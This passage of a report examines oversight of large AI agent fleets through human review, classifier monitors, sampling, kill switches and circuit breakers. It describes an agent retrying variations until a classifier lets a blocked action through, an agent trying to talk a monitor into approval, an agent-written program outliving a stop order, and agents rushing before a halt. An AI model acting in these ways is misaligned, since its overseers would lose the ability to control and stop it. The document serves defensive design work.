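Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than developers with real projects. Its data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so other differences between the groups could explain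 some of the gap.

Many users turn approval requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information, for instance because it showed a harmless-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time.

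People do push back when they have something to decide. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though some of those rejections are probably matters of taste. The retailer's reviewers would likewise do better if they saw "Refund $60 for a parcel the courier says it delivered; third refund this month" instead of a tool name and an order number.

Research from before language models found similar habits. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, an effect known as alert fatigue.

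People also trust automation too much. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with no computer aid responded correctly to 97% of problems, while people whose aid failed to warn them of the same problems responded correctly to 59%. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

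Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. The retailer's reviewers would be looking for one error in 1,000.

If reviewers become less reliable as they review more actions, extra review can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional action until reliability reaches 20%. The test set had 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard. When the reviewer judged all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64% of actions that a model rated riskiest, that share fell to 42%.

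An attacker could hide one malicious action among harmless ones. With a rule that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a rule that sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero.

These results depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh. But their decline from 17% to 5% suggests that it is reasonable to assume fatigue.

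### Floods from outside

The retailer can at least decide how many actions its fleet takes. Organisations that accept reports, comments or papers from the public can't.

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2025 its maintainers received many worthless, machine-written reports of security flaws. According to LWN, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

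Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on his blog, that junk had not been a problem since March, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. His *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026 describes 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier. A junk filter doesn't help with these reports, because most describe something that needs fixing. In *The pressure* (2026), he warned that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive.

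In July the maintainers closed the intake for the whole month. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened, but they received seven in the first week, about the usual number, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026. One was a real, low-severity vulnerability. At more than one report a day, a month's closure should have held back at least 30, so most seem to have gone elsewhere or never been written.

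This is one project's experience, and Stenberg notes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that other security teams he belongs to saw no real slowdown that month. Nobody yet knows whether attackers found the flaws that researchers didn't report.

Ignoring automated reports altogether would be dangerous, because Anthropic's scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. But Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* also describes an email of 5 November in which the scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the change recommended in one report would have created the flaw it was supposed to prevent. Since 26 October the project has handled minor reports in public so that outsiders can share the work, but this also lets attackers see the flaws earlier.

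Others report similar pressure:

| Recipient | Change in volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel security list | From 2–3 reports a week to 5–10 a day in two years | Mostly correct |
| HackerOne | Up 76% in the year to March 2026 | About 25% confirmed exploitable, a steady share |
| Bugcrowd | More than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 | Mostly false or poor |

The Linux figures come from the developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026). Tarreau says the team had to bring in more maintainers and now sees duplicate reports daily. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run programmes that pay people for finding flaws. HackerOne's figures come from an announcement on Business Wire, and Bugcrowd's come from Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

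Organisations are fixing critical flaws faster, but their backlogs are still growing. HackerOne (2026) reports that organisations cut the average time to fix critical flaws by 61% in two years, while the number of open valid reports rose by 131%. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in open-source software, paused new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had shifted.

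Floods like this don't require language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million, mostly in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had used software and invented names to submit 7.7 million against the repeal.

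Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take 180 people about a year. A regulator that only wants to know the arguments can read one copy of each standard letter, but counting the letters would have been a meaningless measure of public opinion. Language models now make it easy to word every letter differently, so duplicates are harder to group.

Academic peer reviewers are under strain too. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, though the field's growth probably explains much of the rise. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large conference, but only 1% of the papers. If that is right, overloaded reviewers are handing their work to models, and editors may wrongly believe that a person has checked a paper. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires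 Verification-First AI* (2026) describes the problem as one of scarce attention, with effort drifting towards whatever the system measures.

### Choosing what people look at

The retailer has several ways to spend its reviewers' time. The table uses two minutes a case, except for groups, which take ten.

| Method | Cases a day | Staff hours a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every account closure | 10,000 | 333 | Wrong edits and refunds |
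| Check 1,200 actions at random | 1,200 | 40 | Nearly all individual errors |
| Judge flagged actions in 200 groups | 200 | 33 | An odd case inside a group |
| Delay closures and tell the customer | Only objections | Few | Errors that nobody objects to |
| Let a model flag actions for people | 4,000 | 133 | Whatever the model misses |

*Reviewing only irreversible actions.* Account closures, which are irreversible, make up 1% of the fleet's actions. Checking them all would take 42 reviewers and cost about $8,300 a day at $25 an hour, while wrong closures cost an average of $200 a day. Checking every closure makes sense only as insurance against a day when thousands go wrong, and a few reviewers would notice such a day almost as quickly as 42.

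The method also depends on a complete list of irreversible actions. A fraudster might persuade a copy to change the phone number on an account and later use the new number to reset the password. The retailer can easily change the number back, but it can't undo what the fraudster does with the account.

*Random sampling.* If a fault spoiled one action in 100, a random sample of 1,200 actions a day would contain about 12 errors, and reviewers would probably find the first within a couple of hours. At the fleet's ordinary rate of one serious error in 100,000, however, the sample would contain one only about every 83 days. Random checks can therefore find common faults but are nearly useless for preventing scattered ones. They are the only method in the table that covers actions no rule or model flagged, so they can reveal what the other methods miss. The retailer could check closures more often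 than edits, since mistaken closures do more harm.

*Grouping similar cases* lets four people do the work of 42 if software sorts the 10,000 flagged actions into 200 groups of about 50 and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each group. The reviewer also sees the total. In the earlier example of a delivery failure that affects 50,000 customers, the reviewer could see that paying $60 to each would total $3 million, and ask whether the retailer wants to pay that much.

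But grouping makes the reviewer's own errors correlated, because one wrong judgement then affects 50 customers. The reviewer can also miss bad cases in a mostly good group. If five of the 50 cases are wrong and the reviewer opens five at random, the chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones is about 42%. Opening ten raises it to about 69%.

The retailer could delay account closures by emailing customers that their account will close in 24 hours unless they object. Customers know better than any reviewer whether they asked for a closure, and staff only have to deal with those who reply. But some customers won't read the email, and few would object to a mistaken refund.

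Delay works well with sampling. Suppose the retailer holds each closure for a day and checks 100 of the day's 10,000 at random, which takes a little over three hours. If a fault spoils one closure in ten, about ten of the 100 will be wrong. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each one will miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times, if the misses are independent. When the reviewer finds the fault, the retailer can cancel the closures that are still waiting. The sample costs about $83 a day in staff time, compared with $8,300 for checking every closure. The email to the customer is still useful for the one wrong closure that happens every ten days, because the sample has only a 1% chance of including it.

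*A model can review actions before people do.* Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage is quick and cautious. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage looks more carefully at whatever the first blocked. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

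If those rates held for the retailer, the first stage alone would send people 85,000 harmless actions a day, enough work for 354 reviewers. Both stages together would send about 4,000, enough for 17 reviewers, but would let through one more serious error a day. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The 17 reviewers would still be looking for about eight errors among 4,000 actions, and would catch one if they were no better than Anthropic's testers. It may be wiser to let the model's decision stand, as Anthropic does. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way, and a person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Gomes and McPeak describe a similar system at Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and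 about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the system misses.

The limit on repeated blocks matters because an agent may keep trying after it is blocked. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries three variations has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. Even so, in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

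People can't be relied on to catch what the model misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. A person and a model may share blind spots, just as two models can.

Another approach is to send people the cases where the model is least certain. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) applies this to peer review by splitting the job into ten parts, such as originality and clarity, and asking people about the parts where the model is least sure of its judgement. That can save a lot of time, but nobody will check a case where the model is confident but wrong unless it turns up in a random sample.

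### Managing the queue

Reviewers' time is a shared resource, and 10,000 copies of an agent will waste it if each asks for help without regard to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem and recommends one central queue that weighs the value of each question against the attention it would use. Agents should keep working while they wait, and withdraw questions they have answered themselves. How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it uses people's time well, because one question may delay 20 others. The paper's model assumes people always answer correctly, so it overstates how well systems that ask a lot would perform.

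Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and monitoring how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to see how many reviewers catch. If 2% of the retailer's cases were planted errors, someone who judged 240 cases a day would see about five planted errors a day, compared with one real error every four days. That would measure the reviewer's attention and probably help keep it up, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

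When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues say the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without such a rule, five reviewers who could together handle 1,200 cases a day but received 1,800 would have a backlog of 6,000 after ten days, or five days' work. The retailer also has to decide what happens to a case that waits too long. If it goes ahead automatically, an attacker can get an action through without review by flooding the queue. If the system cancels it, honest customers lose their refunds on busy days.

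### Can review keep up with a growing fleet?

Critics think asking people to approve each action can't provide real oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers measure agents by speed and accuracy and treat oversight as a separate matter, which leaves users to approve a stream of requests through badly designed tools. It argues that a person in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is going on.

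Others think review can work if it concentrates on the right cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that having people approve each action is already showing strain. It cites Microsoft, which advised a US government consultation that agents should pass only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, even though its own testers did so badly.

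The arithmetic supports the critics' view of individual approvals. If the fleet grew tenfold, the retailer would need 420 reviewers instead of 42, and they would be no more alert than the current ones.

Sampling does better, because 1,200 random actions reveal a fault that spoils one action in 100 just as well in a fleet of 100,000 copies as in one of 10,000. But the harm a small fault can do still grows with the fleet. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,200 rules out only fault rates above about one in 400, so up to 2,500 errors a day could go undetected in the original fleet and 25,000 in the larger one. To keep the same limit on total errors in the larger fleet, the retailer would have to check ten times as many actions.

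Well-aimed review can therefore keep up with faults that affect many actions, but it can't keep the number of rare errors down as a fleet grows. For those, the retailer has to limit what the agents can do, for example with a fixed rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment, however many refunds the agents process.

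## Halting a fleet

A fixed rule can block harmful actions that someone anticipated. For the rest, the retailer needs a way to stop its agents. A person can stop them with an off switch, and a circuit breaker stops them automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The retailer has to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, how much of the fleet to stop and who may restart it.

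### Setting the threshold

A circuit breaker needs something that software can count immediately, even if it is a rougher guide than the number of serious errors. The retailer may not hear about a serious error, such as a wrong refund, until days later.

| Measure | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that staff confirm | Any kind of harm | Arrives late |
| Refund dollars a minute | A bad delivery file, large-scale fraud | A real storm looks the same |
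| Accounts closed a minute | Runaway deletion | Misses wrong closures at a normal pace |
| Actions a minute | Loops and retries | Misses bad actions at a normal pace |
| Refunds that a fixed rule rejects | A fault that the rule happens to block | Misses everything else |

Suppose the retailer can count serious errors as they happen. It expects 10 a day and halts the fleet if the day's count reaches 20. If errors are independent, that happens on about 0.35% of days, so the fleet will halt about once in 290 days even when nothing new has gone wrong.

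Now suppose the average is still 10 errors a day, but they come in groups of five, perhaps because each confusing notice from the courier reaches five copies. With an average of two groups a day, about one day a week will have four or more, and the fleet will halt each time.

| Halt at | False halts, independent errors | False halts, groups of five | Time to catch a fault that adds 100 errors a day |
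|---|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | Every 12 days | Every 3 days | 3.3 hours |
| 20 errors | Every 290 days | Every 7 days | 4.4 hours |
| 25 errors | Every 58 years | Every 19 days | 5.5 hours |
| 35 errors | Practically never | Every 220 days | 7.6 hours |

Correlation can also make false halts rarer. A fleet that makes no errors on ordinary days and 10,000 errors on one day in 1,000 would never halt falsely at any of these thresholds. The retailer should therefore set its threshold from its own daily records rather than from the formula for independent errors.

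A daily total of errors can miss a sudden failure. If software adds up the errors only at midnight, a fault that spoils one action in ten could have caused 100,000 by then. Even a running total would stay below its threshold if the fleet issued 12 wrong refunds in one minute on an otherwise quiet day, although the fleet normally makes one serious error every 2.4 hours. A count per minute can use a much lower threshold, such as three errors. Three independent errors would fall in the same minute only about once in 34 years, while the fault that spoils one action in ten would cause three in about three seconds.

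The count per minute is poor at catching slow faults, though, so the retailer also needs a running daily count. A fault that spoils one action in 10,000 would put three errors in the same minute only about once in ten days, but it would push the daily count to its limit of 20 within four and a half hours.

Both counts must also cover the whole fleet. If a common cause led all 10,000 copies to make one wrong refund each, no copy would reach a per-copy limit of three.

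The threshold has to change as the fleet grows. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes how US stock exchanges learned this from the trading halts they introduced after the crash of 1987. The first trigger, in 1988, was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones share index, or about 12%. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by October 1997, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.5%, a fall that had happened on 11 days since 1945. Trading halted that month, and after it resumed the index fell another 200 points and trading stopped for the day. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. If the retailer's fleet grew tenfold and kept the threshold of 20, it would halt before 5 a.m. on a typical day.

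### How much to stop

The retailer can stop one copy, one tool or everything. Stopping one copy makes sense when that copy is stuck in a loop. If many copies are paying wrong refunds, switching off the refund tool for all of them is better, since that stops only 9% of the fleet's actions. Stopping everything is the right choice when nobody knows which actions are affected.

A narrow halt is also harder to abuse. If three wrong refunds in a minute stopped the whole fleet, a competitor who knew how to cause them could shut down the retailer's customer service at any time.

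The halt should work outside the model. An instruction to stop relies on each copy reading it and obeying, and a program that a copy has written could keep running anyway. Cancelling their access keys stops both the copies and their programs from using the tools. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tests an external stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person, and a breaker for repeated loops. He recommends controls that cover the whole fleet and "fail closed", meaning that agents stop if they can't reach the switch. That is safer, but a fault in the switch then stops a healthy fleet. The retailer might reasonably let copies that only answer questions keep running when they can't reach the switch.

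People are too slow to be the only ones who can trigger a halt. Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI's process, as the company described it in September, gives staff 30 minutes to verify an automated alert, and that the company aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In 30 minutes, a fault that spoils one in ten of the retailer's actions would cause about 2,100 errors.

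### What trading halts have done

Exchanges have much more experience with automatic halts than anyone has with halting agents. The best-known success is the five-second pause that ended the fall in the E-mini futures market in 2010. The exchange's chief executive told regulators that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause (*Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, 2010). Nearly half of that drop happened in five thousandths of a second, as the exchange executed traders' stop orders (instructions to sell automatically at a set price). In the three minutes after the pause, the price rose more than 40 points.

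Donohue was defending his own company's system, and the market recovered only partly. FIA, a futures industry body, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

The pause also covered only one market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some falling shares, but Donohue believes that orders then moved to exchanges with no such rule, where the shares kept falling. Less than two minutes after NYSE acted, the share price of Accenture, a consulting company, fell to one cent. The retailer could have the same problem if it stopped refunds in its chat service while copies of the agent that answer emails kept paying them.

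The market-wide trading halts didn't trip in 2010 because the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger. Regulators then added halts for individual stocks and lowered the market-wide triggers. The SEC approved the present form of both in May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

| | Market-wide halt | Single-share halt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average |
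| Length | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | At least five minutes |
| August 2015 | Did not trip | 1,278 halts in one day |
| March 2020 | Tripped four times, always at 7% | Some halts after trading resumed, more often for rises than for falls |

A halt acts only after something has gone wrong. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls among the market's recent improvements. But the rule had been in force for a year before Knight Capital's failure, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it. A separate rule, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, requires futures exchanges to apply their own checks to all electronic orders, so a broker's mistake has to get past two limits. The retailer could likewise put one limit in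 its refund tool and ask its bank to enforce another.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%, so the market-wide halt never tripped. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the SEC staff's explanation. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and for the many shares that hadn't yet opened on NYSE, it still used the previous Friday's prices. A circuit breaker for agents could fail in the same way if it counted errors from a log that ran ten minutes behind.

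The single-share breakers did trip that morning, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets and trade like shares. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 such funds paused. In their sample, the quarter of funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely with it. So separate breakers can trip together when they respond to the same cause.

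Restarting trading was harder than stopping it. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article by the fund industry's trade body, ICI, notes that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or reopening. It partly blames the exchanges' differing rules. Some exchanges returned waiting orders to brokers after a halt, while others held them until the main exchange reopened. ICI represents the companies that run the halted funds, so it had a reason to blame the exchanges.

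As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the market-wide halt tripped on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, it stopped trading in all 9,000-plus shares and funds, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market, but its members run or trade on the exchanges, and prices kept falling after all four halts before they steadied. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but also encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most.

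### Whether an approaching halt speeds up the harm

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it and so bring it on sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which trading surges and prices swing more as the market nears the trigger for a halt, and reports that market data support it.

In January 2016, China's exchanges had rules to pause trading after a 5% fall and close for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the regulator then suspended the rules. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and contributed to its volatility.

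The evidence from March 2020 points the other way. The US index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But there were only four halts, and three came within six minutes of the market's opening, which left little time for a rush.

The distance between triggers may explain some of the difference. China's were two percentage points apart, while the present US triggers are at least six points apart. The MWCB Working Group says that closely spaced triggers may have added to the selling in 1997. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers another remedy, based on theory, which is to halt trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a set level.

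An agent might also hurry if it could see a halt coming. A copy that reads "95% of today's refund budget used" might pay its customer straight away and skip a check. This is a guess about how agents would behave, but the retailer can easily prevent such hurrying by showing the running total only to the program that enforces the limit.

### What goes wrong when a fleet stops

*Half-finished work.* If all 10,000 copies are in the middle of a request when the retailer cuts their access, some customers will have had their parcel recalled but received no refund. At five minutes per request, a clerk would take 833 hours to sort them all out. The retailer could let each copy finish its current request, but if that took two more actions each, a fault that spoils one action in ten would cause another 2,000 errors. Letting copies finish is therefore better for slow or suspected faults, and an immediate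 stop is better for sudden ones.

A safe resting state, in which a task can wait indefinitely without doing harm, reduces this problem. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants as a precedent. Engineers there decide in advance what each part should do in an emergency, because cutting all the power might also stop the cooling. For the retailer, a parcel recall with a "refund due" note is a safe resting state if a clerk can find the note, but a closed account with no record of the reason is not.

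*Queued actions.* Stopping the copies doesn't stop requests they have already sent. In March 2020 the US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts. Staff at the E-mini's exchange had to halt trading by hand, which took about a minute each time. At the retailer, requests already sent wait in a queue for the program that writes refunds. The halt should freeze that queue, and someone should check it before it runs again, because clerks may have paid some of the refunds in the meantime. Several exchanges let traders cancel waiting orders during the halts, and the retailer should let customers cancel waiting refund requests.

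*Services that depend on the fleet.* *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work. The retailer's warehouse, for example, may be waiting for the copies to confirm addresses. Fifty clerks who each handled 240 cases a day could do only about 1% of the fleet's work, so the retailer has to decide beforehand which cases they should handle, such as reports of fraud. A web form can collect the other requests. If the retailer has switched off only the copies' ability to change records, they may still be able to answer questions.

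A halt may also come from outside, for instance if the developer withdraws the model. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to make sure their business can carry on if an AI supplier has to go offline. A reserve fleet that uses the same model would stop too.

Restarting a halted fleet can cause a surge of requests. After an hour's halt, the retailer's copies have 6,000 parcel checks waiting, and new ones keep arriving at the usual 100 a minute. If the copies together stay within the courier's limit of three requests a second, they need 75 minutes to catch up. Without a shared limit, they could send all 6,000 at once and overload the courier.

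### Restarting, and practising it

A market can restart on a timer because buyers return during the pause. A 15-minute pause won't fix a bad delivery file, so a person should usually decide when a fleet restarts.

Software engineers do use automatic restarts for one kind of fault, a service that has stopped responding. In the circuit breaker that Michael Nygard popularised in his 2007 book *Release It!*, a program stops calling a service after several failures, waits, and then sends one test request. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. This method suits the retailer's tools, but the copies must share one breaker. If each copy had its own breaker and tested every 30 seconds, the failing service would receive 333 test requests a second.

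For other faults, the person who restarts the fleet should see evidence that staff have found the cause, repaired or set aside the records it damaged, and checked the queue. That person should not be under pressure to meet the fleet's sales targets. The retailer can then restart in stages, as it would release an update, starting with 1% of copies. If nobody found the cause, each stage should last much longer than usual.

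The order of the restart also matters. Since October 2020, the E-mini and similar futures have reopened five minutes before shares after a market-wide halt, so that share traders have a recent price to go by. The retailer could first restart the copies that only read records, and have staff check the answers against facts they already know.

Drills show whether these measures work. The US systems that distribute share prices test the market-wide halt four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two of the tests. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall, and that one system would have rejected closing prices sent during a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the same month that real halts occurred. The working group wants the larger brokers to take part every year too.

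The retailer could halt its fleet on a quiet night and count the actions that still go through. It should also check that clerks can find the half-finished requests and that it can reach the people with authority to restart the fleet.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to halt. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to suspend it when they have reason to think it may present a risk, and Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute. Article 14 requires such systems to have a stop button or similar control that halts them in a safe state. The Act phases in its duties over several years. It counts only listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk, so an agent that only pays refunds probably isn't covered. The Act also doesn't specify how many errors should trigger a halt or how fast the halt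 must be, whereas the US market rules set both the trigger and the length of the halt.

Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and, according to Gartner, would let the federal government throttle or shut down models. It was still a bill in early September. In October, Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had not made clear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified.

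In September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). In November four UK regulators told ministers that existing law already applies to personal AI agents (KBY Technologies, *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). The Bank of England has been looking at kill switches for AI trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

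Most of the other official material is guidance. The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) counts three major frameworks from the first five months of 2026 that call for a reliable way to halt or override agents. One, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, is advisory. Singapore's framework for agents, updated in June, is also guidance, according to LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Australian Government's technical standard requires government agencies to securely shut down individual agents, but only when they retire a system.

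Someone has to be able to switch a system off when prevention fails, as it did at Knight Capital. Popovski, of the Governance Institute of Australia, argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability, and that organisations should concentrate on preventing agents from acting badly in the first place. Prevention does matter more for actions that nobody can undo.
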